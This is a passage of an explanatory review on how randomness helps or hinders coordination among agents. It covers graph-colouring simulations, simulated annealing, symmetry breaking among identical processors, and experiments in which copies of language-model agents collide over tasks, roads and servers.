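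Randomness takes time to help. In the sparse networks where the researchers tracked clashes round by round, no random rule beat the greedy rule at first. The greedy groups quickly removed most of their clashes and then stopped improving, while the noisy groups fell behind before overtaking them and clearing every clash. Leaving the noise out is therefore better when the deadline is close and a few clashes are tolerable. The groups also had up to 10,000 rounds, which would take more than four hours at one decision every 1.5 seconds, the pace of the bots in the experiment with people. The people had five minutes, or about 200 rounds at that pace.

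The useful range changes again when agents act simultaneously instead of taking turns. Kestrel Institute's *Soft Graph Coloring* describes simulations from about 2001 in which every agent followed a greedy rule but acted in each round only with a fixed probability. Groups improved too slowly when that probability was 10% and quickly when it was 30% to 50%. At 90%, so many neighbours changed at once that the result was worse than colouring the network at random. A noise level that works in one system may therefore not work in another where the timing of agents' actions is different.

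### Other networks and more colours

Groups with the same size and average number of links can need different amounts of noise, depending on how the links are arranged. Falk, Eichler and colleagues (2023), in *Structural insulators and promotors in networks under generic problem-solving dynamics*, simulated groups of 40 agents with a rule close to memory-0. On randomly linked two-colour networks, groups finished faster with less noise, although with none some could never finish. Very low noise slowed groups made up of two halves with few links between them. Each half quickly settled on its own colouring, the two colourings didn't fit together, and one half then had to change its colouring agent by agent.

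The position of a few links can matter just as much. Falk and colleagues added five links to a ring of agents and searched for the placements that made the colouring problem easiest and hardest to solve. Agents with little noise needed 120 colour changes on average in the easiest network and 2,531 in the hardest. Long links helped these agents by coordinating distant parts of the ring early. But they slowed down agents that picked colours at random whenever they had an unavoidable clash, because each random change disrupted several parts of the ring at once.

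Some groups need their members to match instead of differ. Jones and colleagues proved that the two tasks are equally hard on two-colour networks, which have two sides with no links inside either. Swapping the colours on one side turns one task into the other, with the same chance of success after any number of steps. So the bowtie and its formulas also apply to a group on such a network that is trying to agree on one of two options.

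Many networks don't have that form. In *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, Jones and Winkeler (2026) compared two networks in which agents have to agree. Both consist of five tight clusters of five agents, with four links between each pair of clusters, and they differ only in which members those links connect. When the agents choose between two options, one network has 20 arrangements in which the group is stuck and the other has none. A designer could easily miss this difference in a chart of the teams.

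With three colours, the bowtie analysis no longer holds. If agents toss a coin between equally good colours, an agent with one clash needs at least five neighbours to be locked in (the one it clashes with and two of each other colour), compared with three neighbours when there are only two colours. There are also more ways for regions to disagree. Falk and colleagues point out that a ring has two possible solutions with two colours but six with three, and that seeing one neighbour's colour no longer tells an agent which colour to take. The simulations therefore explain why some noise helps and too much hurts, but they can't supply the right percentage for a three-colour game, let alone for an office timetable. They also don't cover the networks in the experiment with people, because the researchers simulated agents with either 2 or 20 neighbours, while the players had just under four on average.

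A designer who controls every agent may not need trial and error on two-colour networks. Israeli, McCubbins and colleagues (2010) describe protocols that need little memory and use only local information. Some finish in a number of rounds proportional to the network's diameter, the number of links between the two agents furthest apart.

### Lowering the noise over time

If noise is useful early and harmful late, it makes sense to reduce it gradually. Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi proposed a way to do this in *Optimization by simulated annealing* (1983). They named the method after the process of heating a solid and cooling it slowly.

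A program using simulated annealing keeps one complete arrangement and repeatedly proposes a small random change, such as recolouring one agent. It accepts any change that doesn't add clashes. If a change would add Δ clashes, the program accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a temperature that starts high and falls in steps. Freeing the bowtie takes a move that adds one clash, which the program would accept 61% of the time at a temperature of 2, 14% of the time at 0.5, and about once in 22,000 tries at 0.1. Early on, the program can climb out of almost any valley. By the end it accepts almost no change that adds clashes, so it stays in whichever valley it has reached.

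*Random choices* goes too far in saying that a group without global information can't do this because its agents are limited to rules that don't change over time. Each agent could count its own turns and lower its noise on a timetable fixed in advance. It could also calculate Δ, since recolouring one agent affects only the links to that agent's neighbours. But it can't tell from its own position whether the group is ready to cool. A central program can track the total number of clashes and hold the temperature steady while the arrangement is still improving. Agents on a fixed timetable may cool while a clash remains at the other end of the network, or stay noisy long after the last clash has gone. If a new member joins later, agents further away won't know that they need to warm up again.

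Another approach keeps the temperature constant but makes mistakes rarer the more value they lose. In log-linear learning, which *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (2026) applies to distributed agents, one randomly chosen agent at a time picks its next action. The probability of each action comes from the same formula a language model uses to choose its next token, with the action's value to the agent, *U*, in place of the token's score and *τ* as the temperature.

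If *U* is minus the number of clashes and *τ* is 0.5, Left has a 12% chance of switching when its turn comes in the stuck bowtie. Once the group has found the solution, switching would give Left three clashes, and the chance drops to 0.25%. An outer agent would get only one clash by switching, so it still has a 12% chance of doing so at each turn. Borowski and Marden (2015), in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, observe that log-linear learning often guarantees that a group will very probably reach the best arrangement, but in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their modified version makes the growth roughly linear when an agent's payoff depends on the overall behaviour of a few populations. A colouring network doesn't fit that description well, because each agent has its own neighbours.

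### When to start and when to stop

An outer agent in the bowtie can't tell when to stop acting at random. In the stuck state it is orange with one green neighbour, and the same can be true in the solved state. Any rule based on what it can see that makes it act at random in the first case will also do so in the second. Left and Right can tell the difference, because each has a clash when the group is stuck and none when the group has finished. Under a conflict trigger, all agents therefore stop acting at random when the last clash disappears, and nobody has to announce that the task is done.

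The rule works only if the agents in conflict follow it, and in a mixed group those may be people, or agents that somebody else designed. The better rule therefore depends on how much of the group the designer controls. A designer who controls nearly all the agents should let them act at random only when they have an unavoidable clash, and in a large group only after a quiet round too. This condition is also easy to write into a specification. A designer who can add only a few agents will do better with random first at a low noise level, but then needs a stop signal from outside. In a timetabling system, the server that combines the departments' timetables could count the clashes and signal the agents to stop making random moves when the count reaches zero.

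Some tasks have no conflict-free solution. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) tested agents on rings with an odd number of members and only two colours, where at least one clash always remains. One rule gave every agent a 30% chance of updating its colour in each round, and another let only agents in conflict update. On a scale where 100% means having just the one unavoidable clash throughout, the first rule scored 83.2% on a ring of 11 and the second 78.9%. With five runs of 15 rounds each, that gap may be chance, but the conflict trigger clearly gave no advantage. Because the last clash never goes away, the agents beside it are always allowed to update under the second rule. Such a group needs a different stopping point, such as an acceptable number of clashes or a fixed number of rounds without improvement, and both require someone who can see the total number of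 clashes.

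## Identical AI agents that must choose differently

The agents in the colouring networks had different neighbours, so even agents with the same rule usually saw different things. But copies of one agent that all see the same thing will all take the same action if their policy is deterministic. For example, eight such copies of a cleaning agent looking at the same list of eight rooms will all go to the same room instead of taking one each.

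The XOR game is the smallest version of this problem. Two players choose left or right at the same moment, and both score 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy shared by both players can't be optimal in this game. If the shared policy is deterministic, the players always match and score 0. If it goes left with probability *p*, the players differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. Two separate policies can score 1 every time, because one can learn to go left and the other right. Designers often share one policy anyway, because it simplifies training and suits teams of any size.

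### Angluin's impossibility argument

Letting the copies talk first doesn't solve the problem. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic machines can't reliably single out one of their number, however many messages they exchange. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, explain the argument with four processors in a ring. The processors run the same program, have no names, and must choose a leader by passing messages to their neighbours. The argument goes as follows, with compass points added for the reader's benefit:

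1. All four processors start in the same state, so North matches South and East matches West.
2. Suppose that opposite processors always act at the same moments. When North and South act, they are in the same state and have received the same messages, because those messages came from East and West, which also match.
3. North and South therefore move to the same new state and send the same messages. The same goes for East and West.
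4. Opposite processors still match after this step, and so after every later one.
5. If North ever concludes that it is the leader, South reaches the same conclusion. The ring ends up with two leaders, or it never chooses one.

In a real ring, one processor might happen to run slightly faster than the one opposite it and break the tie. But a program guaranteed to work has to work under every possible timing, including when both processors run at exactly the same speed.

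The argument fails at step 3 if each processor has its own source of random numbers. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest method, each of the four processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/4. Each candidate sends a token round the ring, so every processor can count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay in the running, and if there are none, the same processors try again. In each round, the probability of becoming a candidate is one divided by the number of processors still in the running. Four processors need about 2.2 rounds on average, and even a very large ring needs about 2.4.

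However, no number of rounds guarantees a result, since the processors in a ring could be unlucky and keep trying indefinitely. The method also requires them to know how many of them there are, which identical processors can't work out for certain by themselves.

### Drawing ranks

When every agent can hear every other, one round of messages is usually enough for identical agents to choose different tasks. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a protocol based on a 2005 result by John Case and colleagues. Each agent draws *k* random bits and broadcasts them. All the agents then sort the strings in the same way, and each takes the task that matches its rank. Suppose three cleaning agents draw 1010, 0011 and 1101, or 10, 3 and 13 in decimal. The agent with 3 takes the first room, the agent with 10 the second and the agent with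 13 the third.

The protocol fails only if two agents draw the same string. The chance that *n* agents all draw different strings is

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (*n* − 1)/2ᵏ)

With 8 agents and 16 bits, there are 65,536 possible strings and 28 pairs of agents that could tie. The chance of a tie is therefore about 28/65,536, or 0.04%.

| Bits per agent | Possible strings | Chance of a tie among 8 agents |
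|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 256 | 10.5% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.04% |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | about 1 in 150 million |

Patil and colleagues prove that identical agents sharing *k* bits each can't beat these odds, because nothing distinguishes two agents with the same string. But all the agents can see a tie, so they can draw again.

The first row of the table also gives the odds for agents that don't share their draws. If each of eight agents picks one of eight rooms at random, they cover all the rooms only 0.24% of the time. Agents that first compare random 16-bit strings cover them 99.96% of the time. Both groups use randomness, but in the second group each agent's action depends on everyone's draw.

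The draws have to be independent. Copies with the same seed will draw the same string and tie every time, so an engineer who fixes one seed for the whole team to make a test repeatable will recreate the original problem. Giving each copy its own seed solves this, but distinct seeds are already identifiers, so the copies could rank the seeds directly. The protocol also relies on honest reporting, because an agent could make up a number to get a particular task unless the others could check it.

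A public coin toss cannot replace private draws for identical agents, because they would all respond to it in the same way and make the same choice. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that one random bit, visible to both players, is enough for perfect play in the XOR game without any messages. If the bit is 0, the first player goes left and the second goes right, and if it is 1, they do the reverse. This requires each player to have its own rule for reading the bit, so the players are not identical to begin with. The public bit only determines who gets which role, which is useful when one role is worse than the other.

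### Random ranks inside a trained network

Patil and colleagues built the protocol into a neural network called Diamond Attention. Attention sets how much each piece of a network's input, here the other agents and the available tasks, affects its output. At every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 that all the others can see, then ignores every agent with a lower number. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the tasks, while the one with the lowest considers the tasks and all its teammates. The agents share one set of trained weights, but they can act differently because the weights are applied to different inputs.

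The researchers tested this on the XOR game and on a version in which three players must each choose a different one of three actions.

| Success rate | Trained and tested with two players | Trained with two, tested with three | Trained and tested with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranks | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Agents choosing in a fixed order | 1.0 | 0.0 (0.44 if sampled) | 1.0 |
| Other shared policies, likeliest action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
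| Other shared policies, sampled action | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The rival methods score near 0.5 only when they sample their actions, and they score 0 when they take the most likely action, as the theory predicts. The paper's summary gives the first score but describes the methods as deterministic.

The agents also got a perfect score without random ranks when they chose one after another in a fixed order and each saw the earlier choices. Patil and colleagues accept that their method has no advantage in coordination when such an order is available, but they argue that identical agents with nobody to organise them would first have to agree on the order, which is the same problem again. That is right, but it applies only to teams that nobody organises.

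The middle column shows that agents trained in pairs, with three actions to choose from, failed every time in a team of three, which is worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the lowest-ranked agent saw two teammates, which never happened in training. A rank makes agents different, but a trained network still has to learn what each rank should do. With five players, training failed even with extra rewards to guide it, because random play earns a reward less than 4% of the time. The plain protocol avoids these problems because its rule, "take the task that matches your rank", works for any number of agents, so a designer who can write that rule down should do so rather than rely on training.

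To test whether any kind of noise would work, the researchers also replaced the ranks with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. On the XOR game, dropout did no better than no noise. It made each agent vary without giving the agents any information about one another.

They then repeated the comparison in a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, where agents trained in battles with five units a side and then fought larger ones without further training. The agents with ranks won 49.7% of the larger battles, while those with dropout and those without any noise won none. In the original battles, the agents with ranks did worse, winning 83.2% while all the others won 100%. Patil and colleagues conclude that the structure of the randomness matters, not the noise itself. The XOR result supports this well. The StarCraft result is harder to interpret, because the units stand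 in different places and so are not identical in Angluin's sense. Ranks may have helped only because ignoring a changing set of teammates prepared the network for a team of a different size. In a food-gathering task, where the agents' surroundings already differed, ranks made little difference.

### Language models that reach for the same ball

Teams of language-model agents are often copies of one model. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two such copies ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. At each step, both agents reached for a ball at the same time, without exchanging messages. When the balls were light, an agent got one only if the other agent reached for a different ball. When the balls were heavy, both agents had to reach for the same one to collect it. A mixed version had four balls of each type. Some episodes replaced the balls with areas to survey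 or rooms to search.

In the first tests, at temperature zero, agents with identical prompts never managed to collect all the light balls. Calling one agent Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because the labels didn't specify which agent should take which balls. Both agents reached for the same ball, collided, reconsidered in the same way and collided again.

Raising the temperature separates the agents on some steps, but there is a limit to how well this can work. Suppose *N* agents choose independently from the same probabilities over *K* targets. The chance that they all choose different targets is greatest when every target is equally likely, and it is then

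(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

This is the same formula as for avoiding a tie, with targets in place of strings. With two agents and eight balls, the chance that they choose different balls in a step is at most 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, whatever the prompt, model or temperature, as long as the agents share the same probabilities. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they would have to choose different balls with eight left, then six, four and two. The chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27.

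This limit is a weaker argument against randomness than it seems, because the agents had ten steps, not four. Two agents that picked evenly at random from the remaining balls would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time, although they would waste roughly 30% of their steps. Unlabelled copies of the language models at temperature 1.0 finished only 11.3% of the time, even with the best instructions that Yuan and colleagues found. Most of the failure must therefore come from the models' shared preference for certain balls, which a higher temperature weakens but doesn't remove. Making an even random pick with ordinary code outside the model would have been a much stronger alternative, but none of the methods compared did this.

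Heavy balls require two agents to choose the same ball, and an even choice among eight would bring them together only one time in eight. When two agents share the same probabilities, any increase in the chance that they differ lowers the chance that they meet by the same amount. Agents that use randomness to separate therefore need to know when to stop using it. Yuan and colleagues saw this trade-off in their first tests, where raising the temperature lowered success with heavy balls.

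Asking each agent to predict the other's choice didn't solve the problem either. The predictions were right about 90% of the time with heavy balls, where the simplest agents already did well, and only about 30% of the time with light ones. An agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. If it then avoids the ball it expects its copy to choose, the copy may do the same and collide with it somewhere else.

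### When a label can replace randomness

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, gives the agents a rule for using their labels. Each agent works out from the task whether a target needs one agent or both, and lists the targets in an order the other agent can also work out. Both agents go to the first heavy ball on the list, and each uses its label to determine its share of the light ones.

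Average success across the light, heavy and mixed versions was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted each other. Both groups had the Leader and Follower labels and ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the gain came from how the agents used the labels and the scene, not from added randomness. At temperature zero, labelled agents using this method finished every episode in all three versions.

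The researchers also kept the reasoning method fixed and varied the labels and the temperature. These are the success rates with light targets, with 150 episodes behind each figure:

| Temperature | No label | "A0" and "A1" | "Leader" and "Follower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A label that distinguishes two agents carries only one bit of information, but here it helped far more than any temperature setting. The unlabelled agents at temperature zero should never have chosen differently, yet they took a target on about a fifth of their steps, probably because the computers running the model were not fully deterministic. After one accidental difference, the agents also had different histories to reason from.

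Like labels, differences in what agents see can lead identical agents to choose differently. When Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the list of targets in reverse order, success with light targets rose from 40.7% to 94.7% for the simplest agents, which each took whatever stood out to them. Their success with heavy targets fell from 96.7% to zero. Agents using Theory of Scene coped much better with the reversed list, succeeding 99.3% of the time with light targets and 93.3% with heavy ones, often by sorting the targets by name.

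These tests were small and simple. Every episode had the same few targets, and the prompt told the agents that they reasoned in exactly the same way. The results are still a good reason to try labels before randomness. Agents need randomness to reliably choose differently only when they have no identifiers, no agreed order of turns, and no dependable difference in position or in what they see. Few software agents are in that situation. A program that starts eight copies of an agent can number them from 1 to 8, and an overseer can then predict which copy will take which task.

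Labels sometimes fail. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* notes that machines may have no clear way to assign unique identifiers among themselves, and that identifiers can get lost or corrupted. An agent restored from a backup may also have the same number as the copy that replaced it. In such cases the agents can draw ranks once and keep them as labels until the task is done. An overseer then has one draw per agent to record, whereas Diamond Attention draws new ranks at every step.

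### Agents that have never met

A label works only if all the agents apply the same rule to it, and agents from different companies may not. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that had to coordinate without agreeing beforehand. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and can switch a light on or leave it off as a signal to Bob. The pair gains 10 points if Bob names the right animal and loses 10 if he names the wrong one. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. With no agreed meaning for the light, removing the wall is the best choice.

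The agents often used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and both described their choice as natural. Telling the agents that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. More capable models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials when it reasoned at length but never when it reasoned briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely removed it at any setting.

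Sorting by name, which helped the agents in Yuan and colleagues' tests, was unreliable between strangers. When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs for the game, the programs often put the animals and the light settings in order and matched them up. Many put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Many others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which put "off" first and made "on" mean dog. Alphabetical order can also change with the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

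Two of the games require agents to take different roles. In one, agents at opposite ends of a tunnel must swap places, but the middle has room for only one. Hayler and colleagues modelled it on a real incident in which two Waymo cars each tried to let the other go first. Programs written by different models failed in 17% of games. Two programs written separately by the same model did no better, failing in 20%. In the other game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents, choosing each move as they played, failed in 14% of games.

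The researchers propose a short text of shared principles that all developers would give their agents. It tells an agent to avoid any signal or division of roles that would work just as well the other way round. In the game with the light, every pair chose the safe 5 points in tests of several recent models. On the bridge, Grok's average score improved from about −150 to −16, which suggests that the collapses stopped. But the share of failed games rose to 30%, because each agent waited for the other to go first. The principle rules out too much for games like these. Every solution to the XOR game works just as well the other way round, so an agent that follows the principle can't solve it.

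A coin toss gets round this without any agreement. If one agent at the tunnel tosses a fair coin each turn to decide whether to enter or wait, it will choose differently from the other agent half the time, whatever the other does. The chance that they make the same choice five turns in a row is about 3%. Only one of the agents has to act at random, so one company can build this in without consulting the other. It suits the tunnel because a failed attempt wastes only a turn. On the bridge, a few unlucky tosses could end the game, so the agents would need a label or an agreed order before they set out.

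## AI agents crowding a shared resource

When eight cleaning agents have to take one room each, a single clash spoils the result. With many shared resources, a small imbalance does little harm. If 50 drivers choose between two identical roads, a split of 27 to 23 is almost as good as an even one, and it doesn't matter which drivers take which road. This is a congestion game, in which each player picks a resource and each resource becomes less valuable as more players pick it. Servers, bandwidth and electricity can work the same way.

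### What coin flips would achieve

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on crowding with AI agents, reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. In their game, *N* drivers choose between two roads every morning, and a road with *n* drivers takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. A nearly empty road takes about 20 minutes, one with half the drivers takes 60, and one with all of them takes 100.

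If a share *p* of the drivers takes the first road, the average trip in minutes is

*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)²

An even split therefore gives 60 minutes, the best possible average. It is also stable, because with 25 drivers on each road, anyone who switched would be the 26th on the other road and would take 61.6 minutes.

Now suppose that every driver tosses a fair coin. The share *p* is then one half on average, so the average of (*p* − ½)² is simply the variance of *p*. The number of heads in *N* tosses has a variance of *N*/4, which makes the variance of the share 1/(4*N*). The average trip is

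60 + 160/(4*N*) = 60 + 40/*N*

That is 60.8 minutes for 50 drivers and 62.0 for 20. For 1,000 drivers, using coins instead of a perfect plan adds an average of 2.4 seconds per driver. If the others keep flipping coins, no driver can gain by choosing a road without one, because both roads have the same expected time. An overseer couldn't predict which road a particular driver will take, but would know that each road will carry between 18 and 32 of the 50 drivers on about 97% of mornings.

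These results depend on the tosses being independent. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* if each pair of drivers' choices has a correlation of *ρ* (0 for independent choices, 1 for identical ones). With 50 drivers, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the average trip from 60.8 to 68.6 minutes. Adding drivers would then help little, because the extra time can't fall below 40*ρ*, or 8 minutes.

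### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki and colleagues first ran the game with 50 agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.7. The software assigned roads at random on the first morning, and the agents chose their own on the next 59. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times for the past five days, and a traffic broadcast. In the prompt, the researchers also asked the agent to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

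The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of each. The first said there was no report. The second gave yesterday's travel time on both roads. The third was a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth gave the same tip but warned that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the recommended road might become congested.

| Broadcast | Average trip | Agents choosing yesterday's emptier road | Agents changing road each morning |
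|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 min | 96% | 99% |
| Yesterday's times | 71 min | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 min | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 4% | 7% |

Without a report, the agents tended to switch to the less busy road at the same time. In one run, the roads carried 29 and 21 agents on the second morning. The next day, all 29 agents on the busier road switched but only two of the other 21 did, so the split became 2 to 48. After that, nearly everyone switched every day and ended up in the same crowd on the other road. The tip worked best because about half the agents followed it.

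With the warning, the result was equally bad, but agents rarely switched roads. On a typical morning, 47 agents spent 95.2 minutes each on one road while three took the other. Any one of the 47 could have switched alone and arrived in 26.4 minutes. Few did, and in similar runs with 20 agents, those that switched to the emptier road went back to the crowded one the next morning. In their stated reasons, the agents mostly mentioned other drivers switching or causing a crowd. The rush to the recommended road described in the warning never happened because every agent avoided it. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to 100 mornings, and the crowding persisted in every run.

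*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) notes that agents with identical prediction strategies either lock into cycles or fail to use capacity efficiently. The runs without a report locked into cycles, and the runs with the warning used capacity inefficiently but did not cycle.

### The odds matter as much as the draw

These agents were already partly random, since a language model at a temperature of 0.7 samples its words. But independent draws don't help when all the agents share the same lopsided probabilities. If each of 50 agents independently takes the empty road with a probability of 4%, the average trip is 94 minutes, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Raising the temperature to 1.0 changed little. All five runs with the warning still got stuck, with an average trip of 91.5 minutes.

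A small amount of deliberate randomness wouldn't have solved the group's problem either. Suppose each agent tossed a fair coin to choose its road on some share of mornings and otherwise behaved as before. By the same formula, tossing on 10% of mornings would cut the average trip only from 94 to about 88 minutes, and tossing on 50% would cut it to about 69. In the colouring game, 10% was enough because one random move could get a whole group unstuck. On the roads, a random choice mostly helps by moving one more driver, and about half the group needs to move.

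These figures are calculations. Ezaki and colleagues used the coin-flip times as a reference and never ran a group of agents told to flip coins. The closest test in their study was a simulation of simple learners without a language model. Each learner estimated the travel time on both roads and chose at random, favoring the road it expected to be faster. The learners averaged 61.0 minutes when they knew only their own past trips, about the same as with coin flips. The average rose to 90.7 minutes when all of them also received the previous day's times, because the shared report moved everyone's odds in the same direction at once.

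Mori and Johnson's experiments point to the same problem, although the two researchers explain it differently. They had small groups of language-model agents decide repeatedly whether to use a resource with limited capacity. If four agents each flipped a coin, they would overload a resource with room for two in 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson blame correlated reasoning, but in a related test, three agents with an "optimist" prompt made almost uncorrelated choices and still overloaded a resource with room for one in 89% of rounds, because they asked for it too often. The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak, because the runs used different prompts and methods of randomising, and the models, such as GPT-4, are now old.

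### Warning only some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues also balanced the roads without adding randomness. They gave the tip and warning to some agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest.

| Agents warned, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip | 71 min | 65 min | 69 min | 80 min | 95 min |

Warning a quarter of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. Without the warning, agents that saw the times chose the emptier road too often, about 70% of the time, while warned agents chose it only 4% of the time. If about 30% of the agents are warned, these biases cancel and the group splits roughly evenly between the roads. In groups of 50, warning 12 agents gave the best result, 63.5 minutes.

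The drawback is that the right mixture depends on how a model responds to each message, which varies a lot between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash already averaged about 86 and 79 minutes with the tip alone, and the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its average under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, got stuck at around 90 minutes in all ten of its runs at that setting, with or without the warning. A mixture tuned for one model could therefore fail after an upgrade, whereas a fair coin works for two equal roads with any model.

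### People on the same roads

The researchers then recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for short trips. Groups that saw yesterday's times averaged 62.0 minutes, and groups that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8. If all 20 players chose by flipping a fair coin, the expected average would be 62.0. Groups of 20 agents that saw the same two broadcasts averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

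As a group, people matched the coins, but individuals did not choose at random. Some regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, and their choices in the first half of the game were a good guide to their choices in the second. The spread between individuals was nearly three times what it would have been if everyone had chosen with the same odds. Stable differences like these can balance traffic as well as randomness does, and they make each driver easier to predict, but the experiment doesn't prove that they caused the balance. The comparison with agents is also loose, because only the agents were asked to think about other drivers' reactions.

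Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups, all with the tip and warning. They knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which ones.

| Agents among the 20 players | People taking the recommended road | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 91% | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |

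The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people learned to take it. With 15 agents, the share of people on that road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People didn't need to know which players were agents to learn this. Even in groups with only five agents, people guessed on average that 63% of the players were automated.

Five people are too few to even out the traffic when 15 agents crowd onto one road. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, which is close to what happened. *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, a theoretical paper from 2026, finds a similar split in its two-route model. When no more than half the players are rational, there is a stable outcome in which all the rational players take one road and the herd takes the other.

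The group average of 71 minutes was lower than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but travel times within the group were uneven. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have spent almost twice as long on the road as the people who chose for themselves. The link between this imbalance and the number of agents is less certain. The imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups (p = 0.004), but this test treats the sets as independent, and some of them shared recruitment sessions. Combining the linked sets gives p-values of 0.06 or 0.25, depending on how broadly they are combined, and these are the lowest values those tests could have given.

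### Random numbers for a crowd of agents

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a later experiment that comes closer to testing randomised load balancing. Nine agents each had one last chance to submit a job to one of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. All nine had learned that A was working again after a failure.

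Most models sent every job to A, so six jobs succeeded and B went unused. Nine agents that choose independently, each with the same probability of picking A, can expect at most 7.40 successful jobs, which they reach when that probability is 0.74. The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another each saw a different one.

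| Average jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The conditions in the last two columns used the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were assigned to groups. Sol sent almost the same number of requests to A in each (160 and 158 of 216), but the grouping made a difference of about two jobs out of eight. Sol's groups did worse with a shared number than with no number, because some whole groups moved to the small server together.

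Haiku ignored its number until the researchers added a rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. Haiku and Sol then followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, but Luna did not follow it exactly. Even when agents followed the rule, the average fell short of eight because the number of agents with numbers below 0.22 varied from group to group. If the agents could see one another's numbers, the two with the lowest could take B and the group would complete eight jobs every time, as with the random ranks for cleaning agents.

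The numbers also have to be independent, and numbers can differ without being independent. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of four agents did best when about a third of them took part in a task. When each GPT-6 Sol agent had its own random identifier, groups did about as well as with independent draws. When all four shared one identifier, 91% of groups acted unanimously, against an expected 19%. In another test, the identifiers were created in the same millisecond, so they were all different but began with the same digits. Sol tended to take part when its identifier was a low number, and these were all low, so 95% of the agents took part.

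Random numbers helped less in *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026). Eleven agents played the minority game, in which everyone picks one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. Six agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and five on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The stronger model lost to the weaker one by 0.33 points a round because its six copies tended to pick the same side, which put them in the majority. Giving every agent a private random number lowered the correlation among the six from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still lost by 0.24 points a round. Judging by the logs, few choices followed the number. This was a small pilot, and each figure comes from one or two runs.

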